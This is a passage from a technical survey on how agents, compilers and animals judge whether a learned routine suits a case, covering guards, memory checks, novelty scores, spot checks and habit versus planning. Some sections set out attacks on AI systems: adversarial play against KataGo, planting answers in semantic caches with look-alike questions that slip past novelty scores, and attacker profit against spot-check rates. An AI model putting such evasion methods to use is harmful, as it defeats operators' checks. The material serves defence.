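They also prove that the check catches an attack with high probability if the planted answer differs substantially from the right one and the difference appears in its opening. An answer that begins correctly and changes one number near the end could fail both conditions. Liang and colleagues found that attackers who adapted to the check gained little, but KataGo's defences also looked strong until other researchers trained new adversaries against them.

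### Whether such attacks are practical

The preparation these attacks need is a possible reason to discount them. The ring adversary took 2,223 days of computing on a single high-end graphics processor, plus unlimited practice against KataGo. People had used KataGo since 2019, and Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had exploited its faults before them. A serious fault can evidently go unnoticed for years when nobody searches for it systematically.

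The effort required falls sharply after the first discovery, however. Pelrine needed only the adversary's game records, and other players have since used ring attacks against several top programs. For them, S was little more than the time needed to learn the method.

The objection is stronger when the attacker cannot practise on the target. Without further training, the ring adversary won only 6% of games against Leela Zero and 4% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. Pelrine did beat Leela Zero, so a person may transfer the method better than the adversary. The results for semantic caches also assume that the attacker knows the victim's question in advance and that the planted answer is still in the cache when the victim asks. These assumptions are plausible for a common question but much less so for an unusual one.

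An operator can sometimes make an attack impractical by removing something it depends on, such as unlimited attempts. If each account can submit only 100 sums, a random search for the 1-in-22,000 failure has less than a 0.5% chance of succeeding from one account and would need about 220 accounts on average. A detector for unusual inputs might also stop some attacks, although attackers can target the detector too. Limiting submissions per account doesn't stop an attacker who can practise on a private copy of the system, and anyone can download KataGo.

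## Checking that a routine applies before using it

An operator who cannot keep bad inputs out can still check whether a routine suits a case before acting on its result. The operator can write a guard for each condition that someone can state explicitly, or measure how unusual each case looks and set the routine aside for those that look too unusual. The operator can also use general reasoning to redo a small random sample of cases and compare the answers.

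These checks miss different cases. In the shop with the $5 bundle discount, a guard catches discounted orders only if somebody thought of discounts when writing it, and a measure of strangeness catches them only if the discount makes the order look unusual. Redoing orders at random depends on neither condition, but if the operator redoes one order in a hundred, about 99% of the discounted orders go unchecked.

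### Guards in compilers

Some of the most dependable guards are in just-in-time compilers, which translate a program into faster machine code while it runs. In JavaScript, x + y adds two numbers but joins the values as text if either one is text, so "2" + 3 gives "23". General code has to check the types of both values each time. If a function has only received small whole numbers so far, the compiler can produce a faster version that just adds whole numbers. This version is a routine whose applicability condition is that both values are small whole numbers.

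V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser, checks that its compiled code suits the values it receives, according to V8's documentation. An interpreter, which is slower but works for any values, first runs a function and records the types of the values it handles. The compiler then uses this record to produce a faster version, with checks on the types it has assumed. If a check fails, V8 rebuilds the state that the interpreter would have had at that instruction, and the interpreter carries on from there. Engineers call this deoptimisation. It takes some time, but it prevents errors such as using whole-number addition on text.

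When a number in V8 outgrows the format for small whole numbers, the check fails and the interpreter continues with a format that can hold it. The Ariane 5 rocket had no such fallback, and its measuring unit shut down when a number outgrew a 16-bit format.

Checking a guard has to take less time than the routine saves, as with the conditions of Soar's rules. Some guards take almost no time to check. *Understanding and Finding JIT Compiler Performance Bugs* (2026) describes how HotSpot, a compiler for Java, can leave out the test for null, the value that means "no object", and let the program use the object directly. If the object turns out to be null, the operating system sends a signal, and HotSpot deoptimises.

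The types a program handles can also change permanently. *PEP 659* (Shannon, 2021) proposed a Python interpreter that specialises its code to the current types and adapts when they change. In such a system, repeated guard failures are also a sign of drift.

A compiler has several advantages over an agent with a stored skill. It can test a value's type exactly, and it can always return to the general code. It also chooses its own assumptions, so it can record what to test. Flückiger (2017), in *Correctness of Speculative Optimizations with Dynamic Deoptimization*, showed that several standard optimisations are surprisingly easy to prove correct when the compiler's assumptions are written explicitly in the program.

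The shopping routine is harder to guard because testing its exact condition means comparing every pair's discount with that pair's extra cost, which takes about as much work as pricing all sixteen baskets. A simpler guard could test only whether the shop offers any discount on the order. It would also send the order with the harmless $3 discount to general reasoning, which wastes a little time but cannot cause an error. A guard can therefore reject some cases where the routine would work, as long as every case it passes meets the applicability condition.

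### Guards for written skills

A written skill usually mixes its assumptions with examples, comments and links, so the assumptions have to be found before they can be tested. Fan and colleagues built a program called SkillGuard to find them. Suppose a skill for publishing a website tells the agent to install version 2.1 of a package, and a comment mentions that the skill's writer once tried version 1.9 of another tool. If both versions disappear, only the loss of version 2.1 affects the skill, but a program that checks every version number would raise an alarm for both.

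SkillGuard works in four steps:

1. **Find mentions.** It searches the skill for 15 kinds of text pattern, such as web addresses, version numbers and names of settings.
2. **Label them.** A language model adds assumptions that are hard to find by pattern, such as the expected format of a reply. It then labels each item "operational" if the skill depends on it and "incidental" if not.
3. **Validate.** SkillGuard compares the operational items with a list of known changes, or with live sources such as package registries.
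4. **Repair.** For each assumption that fails, a language model receives the skill, the relevant passage and, where available, the old and new values. It then writes a corrected skill.

Fan and colleagues call the operational items "contracts". A typical skill produces 15 to 40 records, each with a type, a role, a value and the supporting text.

They tested SkillGuard on DriftBench, a set of 880 pairs that each show a skill before and after a change. In 174 pairs, a language model invented the change. Another 107 use real changes from package registries and changelogs. The remaining 599 are controls, in which nothing that the skill depends on has changed. Human auditors examined 176 of the pairs and did not reverse any of the labels. These are the results for several methods:

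| Method | Outdated skills found | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text comparison | 30% | 0% |
| One pass of extraction by a language model | 45% | 0% |
| Probing every value, without contracts | 30% | 40% |
| SkillGuard with its best model | 76% | 0% |
| Simulated trial run in a complete environment | 100% | 0% |

SkillGuard raised no false alarms in the 599 controls, so its true false-alarm rate on such cases is probably below 0.6%. However, 349 of the controls are identical or reformatted copies. The other 250 are a much harder test because they change a value that the skill doesn't depend on, and the rate for those is probably below 1.5%. Two simpler methods also raised no false alarms, so SkillGuard's advantage over them is that it finds more of the outdated skills.

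The best of the five language models found 76% of the changes, and the worst found 24%. The best model, Qwen3.6-Plus, had proposed the invented changes in DriftBench, which may have made them easier for it to recognise. It found 32 of 42 changes, so its true rate could plausibly be from 62% to 88%.

Identifying the failed assumption made repair much easier. A model told only that a skill was out of date repaired 2 of 20 skills (10%), but it repaired 25 of 32 (78%) when given the failed contract. With a plain description of the change, it repaired 12 of 20 (60%). The gap between 60% and 78% could easily be chance, so most of the benefit seems to come from being told what changed. SkillGuard found and repaired 25 of the original 42 changes (60%).

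Some of these repairs may not work. Fan and colleagues counted a repair as successful if the new value appeared in the skill and the old one was gone, which doesn't show that the skill runs. SkillGuard also failed to repair any of the three skills affected by new login methods, which usually require a different series of steps rather than just a new value.

A live test of 49 public skills was harder because SkillGuard had no list of known changes. It flagged 14 skills, including 12 of the 22 that were out of date. Reviewers later decided that the other two flags, which had looked like false alarms, also pointed to real changes. One was a redirected documentation page, although Fan and colleagues' introduction says that such a redirect may be harmless. What a skill depends on is evidently sometimes a matter of judgement. In a separate audit of 200 mentions, SkillGuard overlooked about 17%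 of those that mattered.

Better labelling would not help with an assumption that the skill never mentions. The shopping routine has no text about discounts, so SkillGuard would have nothing to extract. Soar's learned rule for approving crackers similarly lacks the allergy check because the original reasoning left no record of it. A trial run of the shopping routine could reveal the missing condition, but only if the tester included a discounted order.

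One possible remedy is to check the result as well. *SkillOps* (Song, Pu and Zhao, 2026) stores each skill with its preconditions, a validator that tests its output, and a list of known failures. Its planner drops skills whose preconditions fail, even if their descriptions match the task. A validator can catch some errors that the preconditions miss, but only if it tests for them. In the shop, it would have to look for a cheaper basket. Comparing the routine's $8 with the price at the checkout would not reveal the error, because the basket the routine chose does cost $8.

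### Whether stored conditions prevent errors

If explicit conditions are useful, removing them should cause more errors. *COUNTERMEM* (Pu, Tang and Zhang, 2026) tested this on an agent that stores corrections to its own mistakes. For example, a user asks for everyone in a database aged at least 18, and the agent writes "age > 18", which leaves out people who are exactly 18. The agent tries "age >= 18", confirms that the result is better, and saves the correction with the condition that it applies only when the request includes the boundary value.

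Some test tasks, such as a request for people strictly above 18, looked like the original but made the correction wrong. On these tasks, the rate of harmful memory use was 11.8% with the stored conditions and 34.2% without them, so the conditions prevented about two-thirds of the harm. The remaining cases show that an agent can misjudge whether a condition is met even when it has the condition available.

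In another experiment, Pu and colleagues gave the agent valid corrections that belonged to other situations. This lowered its scores by about one point compared with using no memory, whereas corrections matched to the situation raised them by 8 to 18 points. A correction that passed its original test can therefore be useless, or slightly harmful, in a different situation.

Some conditions can be checked without judgement. *When Successful Memories Mislead Embodied Agents* describes an agent doing household tasks in a text-based simulation. The agent, which used a 14-billion-parameter language model, completed 72.4% of tasks without records of past successes but only 20.1% with them, because some of the commands in the records were in an older format. Rewriting 19 of 877 lines in the current format raised its success to 82.1%. With records made in the current format, it completed 79.9%, so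 the old methods were sound and only the commands needed updating. Comparing each stored command with those the simulation accepts would be an exact check and take little computation. The paper's remedy used a fixed list of translations, which cannot repair a command missing from the list.

### Checking a memory before acting on it

Facts such as a customer's address also go out of date. *From Model Scaling to System Scaling* (2026) recommends treating anything an agent retrieves from memory as a hypothesis until the agent has checked it against the live environment. But an agent that checks everything loses much of the saving from memory, so it matters which facts it checks and when.

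In *Grounding Agent Memory*, Suresh, Mak and colleagues (2026) checked memories before saving them rather than before using them. After each task, a second agent with read-only access to the environment tests a proposed memory and then decides whether to save it. They evaluated this method on 40 questions about a database whose layout changed halfway through. The main agent answered 39% correctly without memory, 70% with ordinary memory and 73% with tested memory. The difference between 70% and 73% is well within the margin of error, so nearly all the improvement came from having a memory at all. Checks made after one task also cannot catch a change that happens before the next.

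An agent can instead check a fact just before using it. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?*, argue that whether to do so depends on the planned action as well as the memory. Suppose a shop's agent remembers a customer's address, with a 5% chance that it is wrong. Checking it costs $0.50, and declining to send the parcel costs $4. If the check is always right, and the agent declines when the address proves wrong, checking costs on average

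$0.50 + 0.05 × $4 = $0.70.

Sending the parcel without checking costs the shop, on average, 5% of what it would lose if the parcel went astray. For documents worth $10, that is $0.50, so the agent should send them without checking. For a camera worth $500, it is $25, so the agent should check first. Sending without checking and checking first cost the same when the contents are worth $14.

A check is worth running only if its result could change what the agent does, so an unreliable check can be worthless when the stakes are very high. If the check is right only 90% of the time, an address that passes it still has a 0.6% chance of being wrong. For an item worth $1,000, that is an expected loss of almost $6, which is more than the $4 cost of declining. The agent should therefore decline whatever the check shows.

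Wang and colleagues built this calculation into a program and ran it three times on each of 640 test cases. The program let no harmful actions through and blocked no safe ones, and its checks cost 34% less than those of a fixed policy with the same information. Checking every relevant fact let harmful actions through in 24% of cases, probably because the tests included unverifiable facts and unreliable checks. The tests were unusually dangerous, though, since an agent that never checked did harm in two-thirds of them. On a second set of tasks, a simpler version of the program saved 21% but blocked some safe actions.

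### Scores for unfamiliar inputs

A novelty score measures how far a new case lies from the cases a routine has handled before, and an operator can set the routine aside when the score is too high. Researchers call this out-of-distribution detection. Unlike guards and memory checks, it doesn't require anyone to name what might be wrong.

A common choice is the Mahalanobis distance. If z is a list of numbers describing the new case, μ is the average of past cases, and Σ describes how the numbers vary together, then

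D² = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ).

When the numbers vary independently, this simply counts how many standard deviations each one is from its average, squares these counts and adds them up. Suppose an operator describes each shopping order by the number of products on offer (average 8, standard deviation 2) and their average price ($6.50, standard deviation $1). The discounted order has eight products with an average price of exactly $6.50, so

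D² = ((8 − 8) / 2)² + ((6.50 − 6.50) / 1)² = 0.

By this measure, no order could look more normal, yet the routine gets it wrong. Now suppose the shop starts to stock expensive brands, and an order has 16 products averaging $9.50:

D² = ((16 − 8) / 2)² + ((9.50 − 6.50) / 1)² = 25.

This order is five standard deviations from normal, but the routine still finds the cheapest basket if there are no discounts. The score flags this harmless order and passes the dangerous one. The operator could add the discount size to the description, but someone who has thought of discounts could write a guard instead.

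For a neural network, z is usually taken from the network's internal features, which it learned in training. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that this makes the problem worse, because a network learns the features that distinguish its own categories and training does not push it to learn others. They trained a network on pictures of airplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. When a dog was compared with a familiar picture, a score of this type rated the dog as more novel only 53.7% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. By the same argument, if a network approves crackers without representing their ingredients, a novelty score computed from its features cannot react to peanut oil.

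Irrelevant features also hide real differences. When Li and colleagues kept only the features that best separated familiar from unfamiliar pictures, the detector's score improved by more than 10 percentage points on average. But choosing those features required examples of the unfamiliar pictures, and features that worked well for one set of pictures made the detector worse on others.

Another common score is the network's confidence in its chosen label. A network trained only to tell cats from dogs may label an airplane as one or the other with high confidence, because it has no better label to choose. It may also have low confidence on an ambiguous picture of a cat, even though it was trained to recognize cats. Li and colleagues conclude that these methods have no simple fix, and that larger models and training on examples of unfamiliar pictures don't address the cause.

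Their argument shows that a novelty score cannot guarantee safety, but the scores can still be useful. Li and colleagues acknowledge that some do reasonably well on standard tests, and a case that looks completely unlike earlier ones probably deserves extra checking. The scores are weakest when a familiar problem has one decisive change, as in the altered puzzles.

An attacker who knows how the novelty score works can also make a harmful input look familiar. The attack on semantic caches used questions whose vectors were close to the target question's, so a novelty score that measured distance between those vectors would have rated the questions as familiar. A detector that used other features might have noticed them, unless the attackers had prepared for it too.

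### Redoing a random share of cases

In a random spot check, the operator uses general reasoning to redo a fixed share of cases, chosen at random, and investigates whenever the result differs from the routine's answer. This can reveal a missing condition that nobody has thought of, provided that the general reasoning gets the case right.

The weakness of spot checks is that they are slow to reach rare failures. Take the addition routine that loses the longest carries and fails on 1 random sum in 22,000. If the operator rechecks 1% of sums, a check coincides with a failure on average once in

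22,000 × 100 = 2.2 million sums.

By then, about 99 wrong answers have gone undetected. That number does not depend on how rare the failure is, because each failure has the same 1% chance of being rechecked. A rarer failure takes longer to find, but its errors also accumulate more slowly. Whether 99 errors are acceptable depends on how much harm each one does. Overpaying by $1 99 times would be a small expense, but sending peanut oil to 99 people with a peanut allergy would be a disaster.

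The same calculation applies to an attacker who repeats one failing input. In the earlier example, finding such an input cost the attacker $22 and each success was worth $1. If the operator rechecks 1% of cases, the attacker succeeds 99 times on average before a check exposes the fault, for a profit of $77. To remove the profit, the operator has to recheck at least one case in 23, or about 4.3%, and repair the fault as soon as a check reveals it. The operator must also choose the cases unpredictably, because an attacker who can count cases will skip every 23rd one if those are the ones rechecked.

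### Aiming the checks

Testers find more failures when they concentrate on the cases most likely to fail. The longest carry in a five-digit sum requires each of the four leftmost columns to add up to 9, which happens in 1 random sum in 10,000. Rechecking all of these sums takes a hundredth as much work as rechecking a random 1% of all sums, and it catches every failure on the longest carry the first time it occurs. But a tester would have to know about carries already to choose those sums.

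An operator who knows less can divide cases into rough groups and check some from each. Suppose 10 of 10,000 orders come from customers with a peanut allergy and the operator can make 100 checks. On average, 100 random checks would include 0.1 of these orders. If the operator sorts the orders into ten groups, one of them for customers with this allergy, and checks 10 orders from each, the checks will include all 10 allergy orders. The largest group also gets only 10 checks, so common failures take longer to find.

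Agents that choose which information to check can do worse than chance. Nakayashiki (2026), in *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked*, gave language models six short memories from earlier work and let them look up the sources of two. One memory warned against offering a targeted discount because an earlier discount had driven customers away. In some runs, a newer record had withdrawn the warning, and a model would see this if it looked up the source. The models looked up the warning's source in only 20% to 23% of runs, whereas picking two memories at random would have included it a third of the time. When the warning was out of date, the models still followed it about three times in four.

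Nakayashiki then used one of the two checks to look up the warning, regardless of what the models had chosen. Decisions that fitted the newest record rose from 34 to 145 out of 150. This shows how much a well-aimed check could help, but an agent, unlike Nakayashiki, would not know which memory was out of date.

A general instruction worked almost as well in one follow-up experiment. It told the models to prefer memories that state a limit on an option they are considering, without saying which memory was wrong. Decisions that fitted the newest record became 89 percentage points more common. The outdated memory in that experiment was a limit that ruled out the most tempting option, so the instruction directed attention to it. The instruction would probably help less if the outdated memory encouraged an option instead. Showing the date of the latest record for each memory did not clearly change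 what the models checked.

Models that found the problem in these experiments almost always went on to act correctly. In the first two sets of runs, they chose on their own to look up the outdated warning 69 times and made the right decision every time. Qwen3-32B, by contrast, noticed that Fibonacci's rabbits were infertile and then ignored it. The newer record explicitly withdrew the warning, whereas in the puzzle the model had to work out what infertility meant for the answer. *When Memory Lies* (2026) introduces a test that separately measures whether a model notices outdated information and whether it acts on that knowledge. The model first judges which of its notes about a small grid of safe cells and deadly holes are out of date, and then has to cross the grid.

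### Confidence as a warning sign

An operator could also focus checks on the answers that a model is least confident in. If the least confident 10% of answers contain half of all the errors, a check in that group is five times as likely to find an error as a check chosen at random. But an operator who checks only that group will miss the other half of the errors.

According to research cited by Wang and colleagues, a model's stated confidence carries some information, but it is usually too high, and the model can be confident when it is wrong. They therefore don't treat it as a probability. Their program combines the stated confidence with other evidence, such as a memory's age, its source and whether other memories agree with it, and learns from past cases how often such memories are wrong.

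A routine's confidence is least useful when the routine is failing. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% until shortly before it lost its ring of stones, so an operator who rechecked only positions where its confidence was low would have checked too late. An over-general rule in Soar fires without any sign of doubt because it lacks the condition that would have stopped it. Operators who use confidence to choose most of their checks should therefore also check a random sample of high-confidence answers.

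## When general reasoning should take over, and when it fails too

Once a guard fails or a spot check finds an error, the agent needs something better to do than run the routine. The usual proposal is general reasoning, and the case for it rests on four premises:

1. Some inputs fall outside the applicability condition of every routine the agent has.
2. The agent can switch to general reasoning before the routine does its damage.
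3. General reasoning does better than the routine on those inputs.
4. The improvement is worth more than the reasoning costs.

The first premise can be false in a closed domain. The most accurate addition networks handled carries of any length, so an agent with one of them would not need another way to add. But in shops, software and medicine, someone can always introduce a discount, a login page or a drug that no existing routine allows for. The first premise is hard to dispute there, and the argument depends on the other three.

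### Control by the less uncertain system

An agent that has both a habit and a planner needs a way to choose between them. In *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* (2005), Daw, Niv and Dayan proposed a rule that the brain might use. They model habit as a stored estimate, for each action in each situation, of the reward that eventually follows. They model planning as a search through a tree of possible actions and their consequences. Under this rule, the brain relies on whichever system has the less uncertain estimate for each action.

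The planning and habit systems are uncertain for different reasons. A planner can apply one new fact everywhere at once, so it learns a lot from little experience. But a brain cannot search a large decision tree completely, and each further step of search adds some error. The habit system avoids this error by looking up stored values, but it updates each value from the stored value of the next step, so information about a reward takes many repetitions to reach the first action in a sequence. Planning should therefore be more reliable early in training, and habit after long practice at a simple task.

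Psychologists find out which system is in control by changing the value of a reward. Hungry rats learn to press a lever and then enter a food magazine to collect a pellet. The experimenters make the food unattractive, either by feeding the rats plenty of it beforehand or by pairing it with illness. They then test whether the rats still press when no food arrives. A rat that plans should press less, because its plan now ends in food it doesn't want. A stored value contains no information about which food the lever produces, so a rat that relies on it should carry on. The model accounts for four results:

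| Training | Action | After the food loses its value | Explanation in the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | Pressing the lever | Rats respond less | Stored values are still uncertain |
| Extensive | Pressing the lever | Rats carry on | The stored value is now more certain than a two-step search |
| Extensive, with two actions and two foods | Pressing a lever or pulling a chain | Rats respond less | Each action gets less experience, so its stored value stays uncertain |
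| Extensive | Entering the magazine | Rats respond less | The search needs only one step |

The evidence for the last row is weaker than for the others. Studies of brain damage in rats support the idea of two systems. Rats with damage to the dorsolateral striatum keep adjusting to the food's value even after extensive training, while rats with damage to part of the prefrontal cortex fail to adjust even after moderate training.

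The well-trained rats also show a weakness in the rule. When the food loses its value, their stored value for the lever becomes wrong, but its uncertainty stays the same because nothing in the store refers to the food. The rule then gives control to the system that is wrong. Daw and colleagues assume that tasks can change, which keeps both systems from ever becoming fully certain, but this general assumption does not indicate when a particular change has just happened. Rats can detect the change through direct experience. Balleine and Dezfouli (2019), in *Hierarchical Action Control*, point out that even extensively trained rats quickly stop pressing once the lever delivers the unwanted food.

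Later models replace the estimate of uncertainty with a running record of recent surprises, which is easier to compute. The planner becomes less reliable when actions lead to unexpected situations, and the habit system becomes less reliable when rewards differ from the stored values. Kim, Park and colleagues (2019, *Task complexity interacts with state-space uncertainty*) tested a model of this kind on 24 adults, who made two choices in a row to win coloured tokens. The cash value of each token changed from trial to trial. The researchers varied how predictably a choice led to the next situation (90% to 10%, or 50% to 50%) and whether the second choice had two options or four.

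People tended to plan more when they had more options, even though that made planning harder. But when the outcomes were also unpredictable, they fell back on habit. That may well be sensible. Kool et al. (2018) note that planning takes more time and computation than looking up a stored value, and at 50-50 odds it gains little, because no plan can make one outcome more likely than the other.

Nobody knows whether the brain has a separate mechanism for comparing habit and planning. Balleine and Dezfouli suggest that a fast habit might finish before planning starts, leaving nothing to compare. For anyone designing an agent, that possibility makes it important that a routine can be stopped after it has begun.

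### Abandoning a routine halfway

Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999) proved that an agent can improve on its multi-step routines just by sometimes stopping them early. They call such a routine an option, which consists of the situations in which it can start, a way of choosing actions, and a rule for when to stop. An agent that treats options as indivisible picks one, follows it to the end and then picks another.

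Suppose that the agent is in situation s, partway through option o, and knows two values:

- **Q(s, o):** what it can expect if it finishes o and then chooses as usual
- **V(s):** what it can expect if it drops o now and chooses afresh as usual.

According to the interruption theorem, an agent that drops a routine o in state s whenever continuing has a lower expected value than choosing again, Q(s, o) < V(s), does at least as well on average, from every starting point, as one that always finishes its routines. It does strictly better from any starting point where it has some chance of making such a switch.

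To see why, imagine an agent that allows interruptions only during its next option, then runs every later option to completion. It switches only when a new choice has a higher expected value than Q, the value of continuing, so on average it does at least as well as it would without interruptions. The same reasoning applies if it also allows interruptions during the option after that, and so on, until it always allows them.

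Take a driver whose way home has two parts, 20 minutes from the office to the station and 15 minutes from the station to the house. Ten minutes into the first part, the road passes a lane that leads home in 18 minutes. If the value of a journey is minus the number of minutes left, then at the lane

Q = −(10 + 15) = −25 and V = −18.

The driver turns off and gets home in 28 minutes instead of 35. In a larger example from Sutton and colleagues, an agent crossed an open space using seven options, each heading straight for one landmark. It took 600 steps when it went all the way to each landmark and 474 when it could switch options early. The shortest possible route took 425 steps, so interruption removed 72% of the extra steps.

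This improvement takes almost no computation, because the agent only compares values it has already worked out. But those values must still be correct. Suppose roadworks have closed the lane and the detour takes 40 minutes. A driver who relies on the old figure of 18 minutes turns off anyway and gets home after 50 minutes, 15 minutes later than by the usual route.

The opposite mistake is harder to notice. Suppose the lane normally takes 30 minutes, so the driver is right to continue to the station. Today an accident ahead has increased the remaining time from 25 minutes to 60. The driver still compares the stored values of 25 and 30, stays on the road, and gets home after 70 minutes instead of 40. To avoid this, the driver would need to reason generally, by getting a traffic report and working out the times again, and the theorem doesn't account for the effort that takes.

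### Sequences that run without looking

An agent cannot reconsider a routine in response to something it has not observed, and well-practised sequences can run with few observations. In a classic test, rats start in the south arm of a cross-shaped maze and learn to turn right for food in the east arm. The experimenters then start them in the north arm. Rats that navigate by their surroundings turn left and reach the food, but overtrained rats may still turn right and end up in the west arm.

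*Investigating habits* (Smith and Graybiel, 2014) describes what happens in the brain as such a sequence forms. Smith, Graybiel and their colleagues recorded neurons in the dorsolateral striatum while rats practised running a T-shaped maze. The neurons were active throughout each run at first, but with practice their activity became concentrated at the beginning and the end, which suggests that the brain had grouped the steps into a unit, or chunk. When the researchers removed the reward, the early pattern largely returned. When they restored the reward, the practised pattern came back almost in full.

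Smith and Graybiel see evidence that the brain keeps monitoring and controlling a chunked habit while it runs. When researchers use light to briefly switch off part of the prefrontal cortex in well-trained rats, the rats become more sensitive to the value of the reward.

Some robot controllers also work in chunks. A neural network produces several actions from one camera image, and the robot carries out some or all of them before the network processes another image. If the robot performs 50 actions per second in chunks of 25, and someone moves a cup just after the camera takes the image, the robot will spend half a second reaching for the wrong place.

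Shorter chunks reduce this delay, but the network has to run more often. Suppose that each new look costs c, that the world changes with a small probability h per step, and that each step taken on outdated information costs L. A change comes halfway through a chunk of k steps on average, which leaves about k/2 steps to run on outdated information. The total cost per step is then roughly

c/k + h × L × k/2,

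and it is lowest when

k = √(2c / (h × L)).

If a look carries a penalty of 1, an outdated step carries a penalty of 20, and the world changes once in 1,000 steps, the best chunk has 10 steps. If the world changes four times as often, the best chunk has 5. If a single bad step could be disastrous, the robot also needs a guard that runs at every step and takes less work than a full look, such as a force sensor that stops the arm when it touches something unexpectedly.

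### Habits under time pressure

Even an agent that notices a change may not have time to work out a new response. *Interaction between habits as action sequences and goal-directed behavior under time pressure* (Frölich, Esmeyer and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment by Hardwick and colleagues that measured this in people. Participants learned which of four keys to press for each of four symbols. One group practised for 4,000 trials over four days, and the other for about 40 trials. The experimenters then switched the correct keys for two of the symbols. When participants had to answer quickly, the well-practised group pressed the old keys more often than the other group. With more than 600 milliseconds to prepare, the groups did not differ. The old habit was apparently still there, but people could override it when they had enough time.

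In *Does time pressure reveal habits?*, Rafei, Suddell and colleagues (2026) confirmed only part of this. In two experiments, a total of 57 people learned whether to contact each of four pictured organisations by phone or by bicycle, practising for 1,440 trials over six days. In one experiment, two of the organisations then switched to the other method. People gave the old response less often when they had more time. The rate was 19 percentage points lower with 0.5 to 0.8 seconds to respond than with 0.2 to 0.5 seconds, and 28 points lower with 1.1 to 1.4 seconds.

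In the other experiment, contacting an organisation led to a pleasant outcome, either a landscape or a meeting with people. After training, one of these outcomes lost its value, and participants had to stop contacting the two organisations that led to it. Wrong responses became slightly more common with extra preparation time, although much of the increase came from two people who did the opposite of what they were told. Hurried people also more often failed to respond at all, which may have hidden some of their slips. A measure that allows for this improved with extra time, but only by about 6 points, compared with 41 points when the organisations switched methods.

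Forgetting may explain part of the difference. Over the six days, participants' knowledge of which organisation led to which outcome fell from 93% to 79%. Those who knew less tended to be worse at telling the two kinds of organisation apart in the test, though this link was clear only after excluding the two people who had reversed the instructions. More time to think does little to help someone who has forgotten which outcome an organisation led to. Rafei and colleagues also gave everyone the same amount of training, so their results don't show how much of either effect came from long practice.

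Some errors that look like habits may not be habits. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, trained 107 students for either one or three days to press keys for money, then made one of the outcomes cost money instead. With no deadline, students trained for three days were no more likely to keep pressing for the costly outcome than those trained for one. Students who kept pressing were more likely to have misunderstood the change. The paper also reanalyses two earlier studies in which people ate a snack until they were full. People who still liked the food tended to keep working for it, which is not evidence of a habit because they were pursuing something they wanted.

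People under time pressure also don't act entirely out of habit. Wagner, Frölich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent interaction between goal-directed and habitual control under time pressure*, gave 60 people 600 milliseconds to press the key for a target on a screen. In some blocks, the targets followed a repeating sequence of 12 positions, which participants learned without being told. Occasionally two targets appeared, one with an 80% chance of a reward and the other with a 20% chance. People chose the better target 84.7% of the time. They chose it more often when it was next in the sequence, and less often when the worse target was next.

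Statistical models of each person's choices suggest that about half of the participants weakened the influence of the sequence when it conflicted with their goal. For 30 people, the evidence favoured a model with this adjustment over one without it, while the reverse was true for 7. Across the whole group, however, the two models fitted almost equally well. The task also required very little reasoning, because participants only had to remember which two positions paid more often, whereas a driver who meets a closed road has to find another way home.

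The time needed therefore depends on what the reasoning has to do. People needed about 600 milliseconds to recall a new key, but KataGo could search a single move for over an hour and still lose its ring of stones. If an agent may have to act before its reasoning finishes, its designers need to give it a safe action to take in the meantime, such as stopping the robot's arm.

### Cases that defeat both

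General reasoning often does better than learned routines on average. *Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2026) compared 17 fast systems, which choose the next action from a list without writing out any reasoning, with GPT-6.1, which reasons first. The test had 19,663 situations from simulated households, text games, customer service, web browsing and programming. For each one, the researchers asked what the agent should do next and, separately, factual questions such as whether the last action had worked.

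Using reasoning, GPT-6.1 chose a correct action in 88% of the situations, compared with 81% for the best fast system and 76% for JEV, a commercial fast system. But GPT-6.1 typically took 2.3 seconds per situation, while JEV took about 0.2 seconds and cost about a seventieth as much.

But the systems tended to make errors in the same situations. The researchers counted 14 of the fast systems as competent because they were right more than half the time. In 141 situations, all 14 answered every factual question correctly and still chose a wrong action. If such errors were independent, we would expect no situations like this. GPT-6.1 chose correctly in only 40% of those 141 situations.

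The 141 situations are fewer than 1% of the total and were selected because they are hard. At least five of the 14 systems are adapted from another of the 14, the open model Qwen3.8-27B, so the systems' agreement may partly reflect what they have in common. This doesn't explain GPT-6.1's poor result, but the answer key might, because it can count an equally good action as an error. In the three simulated environments, the researchers could work out exactly which actions were best. Of the actions marked as errors after GPT-6.1 got all the facts right, 34% in one environment, 64% in another and 96% in the third were as good as the official answer. Its true success rate in the 141 situations may therefore be higher than 40%.

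One experiment suggests that a situation can be difficult for many systems because they fail to identify the next sub-goal. In household tasks, giving JEV all the relevant facts raised its accuracy by only 5 points, because it already had most of them. Telling it the next sub-goal, such as finding an object or heating it, raised its accuracy by 16 points. A system that reasons for longer may still miss the sub-goal. In similar earlier examples, KataGo's search relied on the same network that had misjudged the ring, and some reasoning models detected a changed condition in a puzzle but then disregarded it.

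General reasoning can also make mistakes that a routine would not. On customer-service tasks, GPT-6.1 was right 71% of the time, compared with 84% for the best fast system. When the right step was to use a tool, often to make a change the customer had just confirmed, GPT-6.1 instead wrote back to the customer in 17% of cases. Four of the strongest fast systems did this in 3% to 7% of cases. The answer key came from successful conversations, so it counts these replies as errors, although some businesses might prefer the extra caution.

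More reasoning is not always the best remedy for a fast system's errors either. Li and colleagues generated 1,200 situations in which the agent had to go through an ordered list of four rules and apply the first one whose condition held. JEV could read the relevant facts from a record of events, and it applied the rules perfectly when given only the facts. When it had to do both at once, it was right 79% of the time. Asking it for each fact separately and adding its answers to the question raised this to 97%. An ordinary program that applied the rules to JEV's answers reached 99.6%.

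The same procedure barely helped GPT-6.1, which went from 92.8% to 93.1%. Most of its errors came from misreading the facts, and it repeated those misreadings when the researchers asked about each fact separately. A fallback is useful only if it avoids the mistake that made it necessary. JEV had trouble combining facts, so a program that combined them for it was a good fallback, but GPT-6.1 needed a more reliable way of reading the facts.

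### When deliberation pays

These results affect whether reasoning is worth its cost. Let p be the chance that the routine is wrong, L the loss from an error and c the cost of reasoning. Let r be the rescue rate, the share of the routine's errors that reasoning corrects. If reasoning never spoils a right answer, it pays when

p × r × L > c.

Suppose that the routine has a 2% chance of error, an error costs 100 and reasoning costs 1:

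| Rescue rate | Expected saving | Cost of reasoning | Net result |
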